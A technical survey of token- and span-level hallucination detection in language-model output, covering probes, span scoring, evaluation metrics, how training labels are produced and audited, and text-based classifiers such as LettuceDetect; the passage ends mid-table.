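# Token- and Span-Level Hallucination Detection During Long-Form Generation

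## What it means to flag a hallucination token by token

Large language models write fluent text that is sometimes false and sometimes at odds with the documents a user has supplied. Researchers call both failures hallucination. Token-level hallucination detection tries to mark the faulty words instead of judging the answer as a whole, and some detectors do this while the model is still writing. Most earlier work dealt with short factual questions, where an answer makes one claim and is either right or wrong. A long answer, such as a biography or the summary of a legal case, usually contains both correct and incorrect claims.

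In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, GPT-3.5 wrote that he "is an American actor born on December 18, 1949, in Pensacola, Florida". The nationality is right, but the birth date is wrong. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) labels 157 such biographies entity by entity, where an entity is a name, date, place or other short unit of meaning. The biographies contain about 120 entities each on average, and 15% of all the entities are hallucinated, or about 18 per biography. Calling such a biography "hallucinated" is accurate but nearly useless, because it doesn't show the reader which entities are wrong. A score of 0.85 for the whole answer has the same problem.

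A system that rejected every answer containing a hallucination would also discard a lot of good text. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark the hallucinated spans (runs of words) in nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from supplied documents. Of these answers, 43.1% contained at least one marked span. Rejecting every flawed answer would discard 68.6% of the descriptions of restaurants and nightlife venues, even though the discarded descriptions averaged about two hallucinated spans each.

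### False, or only unsupported

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on open-ended questions might not, because it is true.

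A *factual hallucination* is content that proves false or fabricated when checked against real-world facts. *Ungrounded content* is content that a supplied source document contradicts or does not support, whether or not it is true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source document gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but ungrounded. If the model had copied 2001, its answer would have been grounded but false.

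The evidence an annotator needs depends on whether the model was given a source document. One RAGTruth answer recommends having a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", but the source passage gives 24 to 30 weeks. An annotator can mark that span by reading the passage, with no knowledge of obstetrics. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. No document came with the question, so the annotator has to look up the prize records, which name Jon Fosse.

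Researchers disagree about whether to count a statement as hallucinated when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. If an answer says that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source doesn't mention payment, Niu and colleagues count the statement as hallucinated, because models often get such details wrong and applications of this type usually forbid unsupported additions. They add a tag to spans that may be true so that others can exclude them. Liu and colleagues count only false claims and exclude "unknown" ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use a language model with web search to label entities, and they put unverifiable entities in the same class as false ones. A detector trained on their labels therefore learns to flag some true but obscure details.

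The older distinction between "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations is not much help here. In the usage that Liu and colleagues trace to summarization research, intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source and extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it. *HalluLens* (2025) instead ties "extrinsic" to the model's training data, and separates hallucination from factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that the two are separated because judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas one can judge hallucination against the evidence the model was supposed to use. Two papers can therefore report "extrinsic hallucination" rates but count different things. A detector for one kind of error also may not find the other. Obeso and colleagues, for example, say their method does not target contradictions of a supplied source.

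### What a detector has to work with

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A rare surname may take several. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the model runs again with that token appended. These next-token probabilities are the signal a detector can get with the least computation, but they don't measure whether a statement is true. After "Flaherty later", the probability spreads over many tokens because the sentence could continue in many ways, and a model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong date.

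The model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its *hidden state*. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, this list has 4,096 numbers. *Attention* is the step that carries information from one token to another. For the current token, the layer computes a weight for every token so far, with the weights summing to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in these proportions. When a model writes from a supplied document, the weights roughly indicate how much a word drew on the document. In models of this type, attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so a token's hidden state reflects only the text up to that token.

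A *linear probe* is a small classifier that turns a hidden state into a probability:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i. The probe multiplies each number in hᵢ by a learned weight from w, then adds up the products and a constant b. The function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, so that hallucinated tokens get high scores and other tokens get low ones. It doesn't change the *generator*, the model that writes the text.

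*Low-rank adapters* give the detector more trainable parameters than a linear probe alone. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. Engineers can freeze it and add the product of two thin matrices, such as 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have about 131,000 entries. A *LoRA probe* (from "low-rank adaptation") trains these additions together with the linear probe, so that the hidden states become more useful for detection. Changing the hidden states can also change what the generator writes.

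### From scores to spans

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) define the task in a form that fits most detectors. The detector takes the query and the answer and gives every token a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for tokens more likely to be hallucinated. A threshold, 0.5 in their experiments, determines which tokens are flagged. Consecutive flagged tokens form a span, which maps back to a stretch of text.

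Suppose the generator's tokenizer splits Flaherty's birth date into "December", "18", a comma and "1949", and a detector scores them 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector doesn't flag the comma, so one wrong date becomes two spans. At 0.25, it flags the whole date as one span, but a threshold that low will also flag more correct words elsewhere. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) adds a smoothing step to reduce this kind of noise, since a token labeled as hallucinated tends to be followed by another.

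The meaning of a token's label is also a little loose. In "born in 2002", an example from Obeso and colleagues, only the final digits may be wrong, yet every token is labeled "hallucinated". A detector may reasonably give the decisive token a high score and the others low scores, so scoring the whole phrase requires a rule for combining them. Obeso and colleagues use *span-max*, which gives a span the highest score of any of its tokens, and they also build this rule into the training of their probes. Yeh and colleagues take the average. If the token scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the phrase gets 0.9 under span-max and 0.325 under averaging, so at a threshold of 0.5 the detector catches the error only under span-max.

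### Entities, claims and timing

A *streaming* detector scores each token as the generator produces it, using only the text so far. A *post-hoc* detector works on the finished text and may use later words. Min and colleagues' detector is a small post-hoc model for checking the output of much larger models. A linear probe on the generator's hidden states can stream with very little extra computation, because the generator already computes those states.

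Streaming limits what the detector can look for. A *claim* is a single statement that can be true or false, and it usually spreads over many tokens. FActScore, a well-known verification method, breaks a text into short claims. One claim from a biography is that Lanny Flaherty was born in Pensacola, Florida. No continuous run of tokens in the biography matches that claim, because the name starts the sentence and the place ends it, with the nationality and the date in between. A detector can't check the birthplace until the model has generated the place. Extracting claims therefore means waiting for complete sentences, and it loses the link between the verdict and particular tokens.

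An *entity*, such as a name, date, number or citation, is a continuous span with clear boundaries, so each of its tokens can take the entity's label. Obeso and colleagues target entities for this reason, and so does *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025). The spans are also short. In the labelled answers that Obeso and colleagues measured, the median length was 5 tokens, and nine spans in ten had 13 tokens or fewer. Even so, a streaming detector scores "December" before the model has generated the day and year, so its early scores are predictions about an unfinished entity.

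Labeling individual entities works less well when the error lies in how they are related. One span in the data of Obeso and colleagues reads "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy and the year are real, but their link to the person may be false. The annotation instructions cover part of this problem by requiring an entity to be correct in its sentence, so a real city given as the wrong birthplace counts as an error. When no single entity is at fault, the annotating model tends to mark a longer phrase. Obeso and colleagues describe such phrases as a minority and acknowledge that they blur the meaning of "entity". Yeh and colleagues also use the term broadly, counting "strategic thinking" as an entity.

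### Measuring the overlap

One group of measures compares the text that a detector marks with the text that the reference labels mark. *Precision* is the share of the detector's marks that are correct, *recall* is the share of the reference marks that the detector finds, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Token F1* is computed over tokens. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) uses it because sound tokens vastly outnumber hallucinated ones, so a detector that finds very few hallucinations can still score well on a measure that rewards it for leaving sound tokens alone. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses *character-overlap span F1*, which applies the same formula to characters. *Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the number of characters marked in both the prediction and the reference by the number marked in either.

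Other measures treat each span as a unit. *ToolHACE* (2026) credits a predicted span only if its IoU with a reference span exceeds 0.75. Exact span F1 requires identical boundaries. *Mycelium* (2026) compares six measures and finds that exact matching penalizes any difference in boundaries, while character counts mostly ignore how the marked text divides into separate errors. It proposes a measure based on containment as a complement.

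The differences are sizable. Suppose the reference marks "December 18, 1949" (17 characters, four tokens) and the detector flags only "1949", with a score of 0.9.

| Measure | Result for this one date |
|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.40 |
| Character-overlap span F1 | 0.38 |
| Character IoU | 0.24 |
| Span F1, IoU above 0.75 required | 0 |
| Exact span F1 | 0 |
| Span-max with a threshold of 0.5 | caught |

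Overlap measures can change sharply when spans are short. Dong and colleagues note that a single-token deviation can cut F1 from 1.0 to 0.2, for instance when the error is a one-digit number and the detector also flags eight characters next to it. Recall is undefined for answers with no errors, so these need their own scoring rule. In training, Dong and colleagues give full marks when neither the reference labels nor the detector marks an error. For error-free answers, Min and colleagues separately report the share of tokens that the detector leaves unflagged.

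### Measuring the ranking

Another group of measures tests whether hallucinated items score higher than supported ones. One of these, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For example, if two hallucinated entities score 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the 0.9 is higher than all three supported scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is about 0.83.

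AUC needs no threshold, which is convenient for research but doesn't help anyone who has to set one. *Recall at 10% false positives* is the share of hallucinated items the detector catches when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags one supported item in ten. In the five-entity example, only three entities are supported, so a single false alarm is already a rate of 33%. The threshold therefore has to rise to 0.5, where the detector catches one of the two hallucinated entities. On a biography with a hundred supported entities, a 10% rate would mean about ten false alarms.

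Two detectors can have nearly the same AUC but different recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Obeso and colleagues tested two uncertainty scores, entropy and semantic entropy, on long factual answers by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Entropy measures how widely the next-token probabilities spread, while semantic entropy samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. Their AUCs were 0.712 and 0.714, but recall at a 10% false-positive rate was 30% for entropy and 39% for semantic entropy.

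For long answers, Obeso and colleagues compute both measures over labelled entities only, using span-max, which takes the highest token score within each entity. The entity boundaries are supplied in advance. Flags on words outside the entities don't affect the result, and a flag on the last digit of a date counts as much as one on the first. A detector can therefore have a high AUC but a poor token F1, and the AUC doesn't show how early the flag came.

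One measure can rarely be converted into another. For a single answer, IoU and F1 can be calculated from each other, so according to *SHAM-Bench* they should rank detectors similarly even though their values differ. AUC and F1 can't be calculated from each other, and a detector that outputs only a list of spans has no scores from which to compute AUC. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which also needs no threshold. A detector that guesses at random has an average precision of about the share of hallucinated items in the data, or 0.15 if 15% are hallucinated, while its AUC is about 0.5.

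A detector's score depends as much on the test data as on the formula. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) reports three figures for a single detector: a span F1 of 0.689 on the paper's own mixed test set, an F1 of 0.818 on RAGTruth for deciding whether an answer contains any error, and an IoU of 0.724 on English questions from another benchmark. Dong and colleagues report that an older detector, LettuceDetect-Large, scores 0.792 on RAGTruth for deciding whether an answer contains a hallucination and 0.589 for locating it. Kovács and colleagues report a span F1 of 0.17 for LettuceDetect-Large on answers about computer code.

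## How tokens get their labels, and how far the labels can be trusted

Training a detector to find hallucinated words takes thousands of answers in which those words are already marked, and testing it takes more marked answers. Researchers have gotten these labels from people, a language model with web search, panels of language models without search, and errors they planted themselves. All of these methods produce some wrong labels. Researchers often train and test a detector on separate batches of labels from the same process, so the mistakes affect both what the detector learns and how it is scored.

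### Human annotators

RAGTruth's annotators could decide most labels by reading the source document. Checking a biography against real-world facts takes much longer, and HalluEntity is an attempt to avoid most of that work.

Yeh and colleagues used existing verdicts from the FActScore dataset, which includes 183 biographies by GPT-3.5, each broken into short facts that were checked against the person's Wikipedia page. Removing refusals left 157. They gave GPT-4o two hand-made examples and asked it to split each biography into units and copy the verdicts onto them. If the fact "Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949" is false, the date gets the label "false". Words that several facts share get "true", and so do pronouns and function words.

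This procedure labels nearly every word. In one of the hand-made examples, two sentences about the actress Marianne McAndrew are split into 29 "entities", including "is", "an" and the commas, and four are false. Without the punctuation, verbs and function words, about ten entities remain, and the false share rises from 14% to about 40%. HalluEntity's overall rate of 15% is therefore a poor guide to how often a name or a date is wrong.

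The high agreement figures measure how consistently GPT-4o copied the FActScore verdicts. Yeh and colleagues ran it three times on a random subset, and the three lists of units had an overlap of 0.813, where 1 means identical lists. For units that appeared in all three runs, Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.984. The researchers then checked the whole dataset themselves, with the FActScore verdicts at hand, and changed little (overlap 0.945, kappa 0.940). They searched Google when GPT-4o and FActScore disagreed. When both were wrong, for instance because Wikipedia omits a true fact, all of these checks could miss the error.

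Mu-SHROOM, a task in the SemEval-2025 competition, asked teams to mark hallucinated spans in answers to questions in 14 languages. The organizers supplied a small annotated validation set but no annotated training data. In *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025) report that they had to work out some of the labeling conventions by trial and error. They first told their detector to report misspellings, such as "Stoveren" for "Staveren". The reference labels often left such errors unmarked, so a detector could lose points for marking a real mistake, and the team dropped the instruction when they found this.

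### A language model with web search

Obeso and colleagues wanted labels for thousands of long answers from each of several models, which is too much text for human fact-checkers. They began with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, but found that it often drew vague answers, so they built LongFact++, which is about ten times larger. Most of it is 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses replicate their DNA. The rest are prompts for biographies (500), research summaries with references (about 1,000) and the facts of landmark American court cases (500). They chose famous cases because the models often refused to discuss obscure ones.

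Each question ends with an instruction to include as many names, numbers, dates and places as possible. This produces plenty to label, and probably more errors than an ordinary request would. The labels therefore describe text from models instructed to be specific.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then reads each answer, picks out the entities, searches the web and labels each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Its instructions are to copy, word for word, the shortest span that contains the entity, to ignore small technicalities and to look for things the writing model has plainly made up. Obeso and colleagues reduce the three labels to two by counting both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated.

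Claude, the annotating model, can hallucinate too, and it occasionally returned spans that weren't in the answer. For example, it might flag a $5 million investment in Facebook by Accel Partners when the answer never mentions Accel Partners. Obeso and colleagues therefore discard any span that doesn't exactly match text in the original answer. This check can't correct wrong labels on spans that do appear in the answer.

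Labeling one answer costs about $0.70 and takes about 45 seconds. At that price, labeling the roughly 22,000 long answers in the training data for five models would cost about $15,400. Doing this one answer at a time would take about 275 hours, but Obeso and colleagues labeled many at once.

In training, every token outside a marked span counts as not hallucinated, even if it belongs to an error that Claude missed. Obeso and colleagues limit the damage from these missed errors by giving tokens inside marked spans ten times the weight of the others, so a probe that flags a missed error incurs only a small penalty.

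### Auditing the web-search labels

A human annotator who couldn't see Claude's labels searched for evidence on 50 randomly chosen spans and agreed with Claude on 42 of them (84%). With so few spans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check also covered only spans that Claude had marked, so it doesn't measure how many errors Claude overlooked. High agreement is also easier to reach when most entities are true. If 80 of 100 entities were true, a labeler that called everything "Supported" would be right 80% of the time.

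To find out what Claude overlooks, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages as conversation. They then had a model insert subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes, while recording where each one went. Claude found 729 (80.6%) of the 904 errors planted in 100 passages. It also flagged 15.8% of the entities it marked in the unchanged text.

Claude missed 175 planted errors, all because it never marked a span for them. When it did mark a span that coincided with a planted error, it gave the right verdict all 729 times. Its weakness on this material was therefore in deciding what to check, which better search results alone wouldn't fix.

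Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, of which 20 are false. The 20% is an assumption, but the rates used here were measured on planted errors. If Claude labeled every true entity, it would correctly label about 16 of the false entities as hallucinated (20 × 0.806) and wrongly label about 13 of the true ones as hallucinated (80 × 0.158). Only 16 of the 29 "hallucinated" labels, or about 56%, would be right. About 83% of all the labels would still be right, because most of them are correct "Supported" labels. The 84% agreement with the human annotator could therefore occur even if nearly half of the "hallucinated" labels were wrong.

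Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Obeso and colleagues warn that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than what a model writes unprompted, so the real error rates of Claude's labeling could be higher. But the planted errors were deliberately subtle, and Claude is instructed to look for blatant fabrication, so it might do better on a wholly invented court case than on a date that is off by one year.

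Obeso and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, annotate 224 test answers, and scored the same probes against both sets of labels. The AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for the probe on the 8B Llama model and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the one on the 70B model. This is better evidence for the scores than for the labels, because the comparison doesn't show how often the two annotators agreed on an entity. Two annotators can make different mistakes and still produce similar AUCs, or they can make the same mistakes, which is a real possibility for two models from one company.

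### Panels of critic models

Min and colleagues instead label faulty steps in worked solutions, mainly to math problems. Web search is of little use for finding these errors. Their method, TokenHD, uses four language models as critics. Each critic flags passages in a solution as wrong by quoting them.

The quotations often don't match the original text, usually because the critic changed the formatting of a formula or a paragraph break. On average, only 64% matched exactly, and only 27% did for the weakest critic. Obeso and colleagues would have discarded the rest, but Min and colleagues ask another model, o4-mini, to restore the original wording in up to three rounds, which raises the match rate to 98%. Every token that overlaps a restored quotation then counts as marked.

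Each critic reads a solution several times, and the token's label is a weighted average of the results:

label of token i = w₁a₁ᵢ + w₂a₂ᵢ + w₃a₃ᵢ + w₄a₄ᵢ, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1

Here a₁ᵢ is the share of critic 1's readings that marked token i, and w₁ is that critic's weight. Min and colleagues choose the weights that bring the weighted averages closest to labels from stronger models on a small held-out set. With made-up weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60, a token that only the two weakest critics mark gets a label of 0.15, whereas a plain average would give it 0.50.

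Weighting the critics brings their combined labels much closer to the stronger models' labels. With all four critics, the plain average has a token F1 of 60.2 out of 100 against those labels, and the weighted average has 78.2. With only GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the scores are 70.0 and 78.8. Adding the weaker critics therefore makes the plain average worse, but has little effect once the weights are learned.

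Unlike biographies, math solutions have a final answer that can be checked. A wrong answer means there is an error somewhere in the solution, so Min and colleagues discard any solution with a wrong answer in which no critic found an error. They also discard solutions in which no token's averaged label reaches 0.5. About 49,000 samples remain, but they are skewed toward errors that the critics could find and agree on.

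GPT-5 and o3 provide the reference labels for testing. Human raters scored the accuracy and completeness of these labels at 4.63 out of 5 for math and science and 4.55 for code. The raters saw the finished labels and had help from another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Approving a plausible label is easier than finding the same error independently, so these ratings aren't comparable to the 84% agreement from Obeso and colleagues' annotator, who worked blind. The two labelers' own scores also show how loosely a "correct" span is defined. GPT-5 scores an F1 of about 84 to 88 and o3 about 79 to 86 against the average of both models' labels, even though each model's own labels are part of that average.

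### Planted errors as training data

Someone who inserts an error into a text knows where it is, so they can label it without fact-checking. Mu-SHROOM came without training labels, so Kobus and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer questions from an existing dataset using retrieved Wikipedia text, then insert a hallucination into each answer. This gave them about 48,000 samples, 12,000 for each of four languages.

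A detector trained on inserted errors may learn to recognize the insertion instead of the error. *ToolHACE* documents such a case in its dataset of answers based on the output of software tools, such as a search engine or a currency converter. One of the dataset's error types is an offer to do something that no available tool can do. In the raw data, 99% of these examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have found nearly all of them from that phrase alone. Two other types could be recognized by length, because answers with unsupported additions ran long and answers with omissions ran short.

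*ToolHACE* replaced the telltale phrase and added similar offers to answers that were correct, along with tools that could fulfill those offers. To address the length problem, it made "clean twins", which keep the answer identical but change the tool output so that the answer becomes correct. A detector can tell a clean twin from the original only by comparing the answer with its source. To check label quality separately, human annotators reviewed 500 examples and agreed with the labels in 90% to 97% of cases, depending on the type.

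Editing the source works well for creating ungrounded content, because the answer keeps its original writer's wording. It doesn't work for factual hallucination, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on the source. The error has to be inserted into the text itself, which may leave traces. Min and colleagues also object that planted errors follow a limited range of patterns and may not reflect what models do in practice, so they label only errors that models made on their own.

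### When the search finds nothing

The data of Obeso and colleagues include the span "Psychological Science, 19(11), 1172-1178". If a model invents such a reference, a search will probably find nothing, not even a page saying that the article doesn't exist, so the accurate verdict is "Insufficient Information". This is the best argument for counting spans with that verdict as hallucinated. Otherwise, many invented citations, which are among the most harmful errors, would drop out of the data or be labeled as correct.

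True but obscure details can be wrongly flagged, because searches for them also come up empty. Claude is also instructed to be skeptical of "highly specific or obscure claims" and to choose "Insufficient Information" when it isn't sure, which adds to the problem. The audit's 15.8% false-alarm rate may be too low for facts that appear only in an archive or a local newspaper, because the audit took its true statements from Wikipedia, so each had a page confirming it. The audit also counted either verdict as a success on planted errors, so some of the 729 successes may be cases where Claude merely failed to confirm the altered detail.

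Yeh and colleagues similarly merged FActScore's third verdict, "Irrelevant", which covers 8.3% of the facts, with "Not-supported", because most of the irrelevant facts were related to unsupported ones. Niu and colleagues tag spans that may be true, which is more flexible because later users can decide how to treat them. Obeso and colleagues could in principle get the same flexibility by training and testing without the uncertain entities, since the three original verdicts identify them.

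### When two real entities are wrongly joined

Claude is instructed to mark minimal spans, but it tends to mark a whole phrase when the error isn't in a single entity. One example from Obeso and colleagues' data is "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson".

Sometimes a labeler can assign the error to one entity, but the choice may be arbitrary. Suppose a biography says that an actor played Joe Kelly on *General Hospital*, when he played someone else on that show and a different actor played Joe Kelly. Changing either the character's name or the actor's would fix the sentence. In a biography of the actor, the natural choice is to mark the character. Yeh and colleagues in effect set a convention for such choices by instructing GPT-4o to label the most informative words if no similar fact shows which part differs.

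Word order also matters for a streaming detector. When the model has written only "Joe Kelly", the sentence may still turn out to be true, depending on which show it names next. If the name is labeled as hallucinated, the detector is expected to flag something that isn't yet wrong.

Long spans also complicate scoring. Under span-max, one high-scoring token is enough to flag the whole span, so longer spans are more likely to be flagged. If each token in a supported span had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a 5-token span would be flagged 23% of the time and a 15-token span 54% of the time. If relational errors make hallucinated spans longer than supported ones, some of a detector's apparent accuracy could come from length. The effect is limited because only a minority of spans are long.

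### What noisy labels do to a score

Mistakes in the test labels usually lower a detector's score. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one entity labeled hallucinated and one labeled supported, in which the detector ranks the hallucinated one higher, with ties counting as half. In the example with 20 false entities, 44% of the "hallucinated" labels belong to true entities. If those mistakes are random, 44% of the pairs contain two true entities, and even a perfect detector can only guess how to rank them. Its AUC would be 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.78.

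The same calculation for other assumed shares of false entities, using the error rates from the planted test, gives:

| False entities per 100 (assumed) | Correct "hallucinated" labels | Wrong "hallucinated" labels | AUC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 14 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 16 | 13 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 32 | 9 | 0.89 |

Obeso and colleagues' best probes reach an AUC of about 0.9 on these labels. If the labels contained random mistakes at the measured rates, even a perfect detector would reach that AUC only if about 44% of the entities were false. The probes are surely not perfect, so at least one assumption is probably wrong. Perhaps Claude makes fewer labeling mistakes on natural text than on the planted set, although Obeso and colleagues suspect the opposite.

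Claude's mistakes may not be random, which would be more troubling. The true entities it wrongly flags are likely to be obscure, and a model's internal states may be similar for obscure and invented facts. A probe trained on Claude's labels can learn to flag both, and both would count as correct on a test set that Claude also labeled. Part of the AUC would then measure agreement with Claude's mistakes, so the label errors would raise the score instead of lowering it.

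The long-form tests score only the entities Claude marked, so an error it overlooked counts neither for nor against the detector. If Claude marks 80.6% of the errors and a detector catches 70% of those, the detector catches at least 56% of all errors. It may also catch some of the unmarked ones, but the test doesn't measure that.

Using different labelers for training and testing reduces the risk of rewarding a detector for mistakes that both sets of labels share. Min and colleagues do this, although two of their four critics and both of their reference labelers come from OpenAI. Answer keys are even more independent of the training labels. Obeso and colleagues also test their probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers. The probes do well there, which suggests that they have learned more than Claude's labeling habits. However, the researchers had the model answer each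 question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the borderline cases, where a detector would be most likely to fail.

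## Classifiers that read the text

Some detectors use only text. They take the question, the answer and any source document, and label each token of the answer. They don't need the hidden states or token probabilities of the model that wrote the answer, so they can check text from commercial models that expose neither. Most are also far smaller than the models whose text they check.

### An encoder with a linear layer on top

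*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) presents a detector that several later papers use for comparison. The detector is built on ModernBERT, an *encoder*, which is a language model that computes hidden states for a text but doesn't write text. ModernBERT takes the document, question and answer as one sequence and computes a hidden state for every token. A linear layer then turns each answer token's hidden state into a probability that the token is hallucinated. This layer uses the same kind of weighted sum as a linear probe, but training changes the encoder as well. Kovács and Recski trained the detector on the human-marked spans in RAGTruth. The larger of the two original versions has about 0.4 billion parameters.

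One answer in RAGTruth recommends an ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks, but the source passage gives 24 to 30. Attention mixes information from the passage into the classifier's hidden state for "20". Training strengthens the features of that hidden state that distinguish mismatched numbers from matching ones.

Kobus and colleagues used the same design for the Mu-SHROOM competition, with XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual encoder. It accepts at most 512 tokens, so they could supply only one retrieved Wikipedia passage along with the question and answer. Its probabilities were also too low overall, and lowering the threshold below 0.5 improved the results. LettuceDetect also has multilingual versions, including one described in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) that covers seven languages and adds Danish and Icelandic.

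These encoders attend in both directions, so a token's hidden state reflects the words after it as well as those before it. This helps when a later word makes an earlier one wrong. For example, the role "Joe Kelly" is wrong for the show whose title follows it.

The same property causes problems while the answer is still being written. LettuceDetect was trained on complete answers, in which nearly every word has others after it, but the newest word of an unfinished answer has none. Each new word also changes the hidden states of all the earlier ones, so the software has to process the whole document and answer again, and a word that earlier scored below the threshold may now score above it. Such detectors therefore normally run on finished text.

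*LettucePrevent* is a 68-million-parameter classifier that reads only from left to right. Since each hidden state depends only on the text so far, one pass over a complete training answer also trains the classifier on every partial version of it. In its developers' streaming test on 450 prompts, its F1 was low, at 38.9 out of 100, but above the 35.6 of the smaller original LettuceDetect model and well above the 28.6 of a LettuceDetect encoder of the same size as LettucePrevent.

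### Inventions and contradictions

On RAGTruth, LettuceDetect-Large finds 54.0% of the text that annotators marked as hallucinated (recall), and 64.9% of the text it flags was marked (precision). Its character-overlap span F1 is 58.9 overall, 64.4 for answers to questions, and 44.6 for news summaries, where recall is 35.5%.

*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Its detector also uses ModernBERT, but it hides one answer token at a time and searches the source for a token that would fit the gap. To do this, it compares the hidden state at the gap with that of every source token, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The detector flags the answer token if the best match scores below 0.68. The best match also serves as evidence that a reader can check.

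During training, the researchers hide whole phrases and place a mask at each end, so a phrase's score is the sum of two similarities and can't exceed 2. Training pushes this score above 1.4 for supported phrases and below 0.8 for hallucinated ones. No one has to mark which part of the source supports which word. One researcher checked 588 supported words by hand, and for 77% of them the best match was either the exact evidence or in a relevant sentence.

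On answers to questions, this detector finds 82.7% of the hallucinated text, compared with 62.1% for LettuceDetect-Large, but its precision is only 40.9%, so its F1 is lower (54.8% against 64.4%). It catches 76% of the text that annotators called evident inventions (content with no basis in the source) but only 16% of evident contradictions.

This method detects words with no counterpart in the source much more easily than contradictions, because contradictions closely resemble the source text. In one example, a pharmacists' association opposes certain laws in the source but "urged" them in the summary. The detector matched the hidden word to "oppose" with a similarity of 0.787 and did not flag it, probably because the surrounding words were so similar.

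The mix of errors therefore affects the score. Yamada and Arase report that inventions make up 93% of the hallucinated text in answers to questions and 66% in summaries. This difference may be one reason LettuceDetect does worse on summaries too, although the alignment method also catches fewer of the inventions in summaries.

LettuceDetect shows a similar weakness on *ToolHACE*, the dataset of answers based on the output of software tools. Without further training, LettuceDetect-Large has a span F1 of 66.8 for offers to do something no tool can do, 55.2 for unsupported additions and 10.7 for values that contradict the tool's output. Contradicted values are short, and this dataset's strict boundary rule penalizes short spans especially heavily. But the same encoder reaches 59.3 on contradictions after training on ToolHACE examples, so its design doesn't prevent it from learning to detect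 them.

### Detectors that write out the errors

A language model can list the hallucinated phrases instead of scoring tokens. Dong and colleagues train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to do this. It reads the document and answer, writes out its reasoning step by step, and then quotes the phrases it labels unsupported. They first train it on 5,090 RAGTruth examples with sample reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping the samples whose conclusions best match the human labels. They then use reinforcement learning on another 10,000 examples.

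In ordinary reinforcement learning of this type, known as GRPO, the model writes a group of eight responses to the same example. Each response receives a reward equal to its span F1, and the software compares it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Here Rᵢ is the reward of response i, and Aᵢ is its *advantage*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight responses miss the error, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the example. This happens most often on the hardest examples.

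SOPO, a method from Dong and colleagues, adds hints during training. When a response scores below 0.6, a larger model that has the correct labels may comment on the faulty reasoning step and ask a guiding question, under instructions not to reveal the answer. The smaller model then tries again, for up to six attempts in total. The reward is the average F1 over the attempts, multiplied by 0.8 for two attempts, 0.6 for three, and so on. A model that scores 0.4 and then 0.9 averages 0.65 and receives 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, less than the 0.65 it would receive for scoring 0.65 on its first attempt. At test time, the model gets one attempt and no hints.

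| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Descriptions from data | Overall span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-Large, 0.4B | 64.4 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 58.9 |
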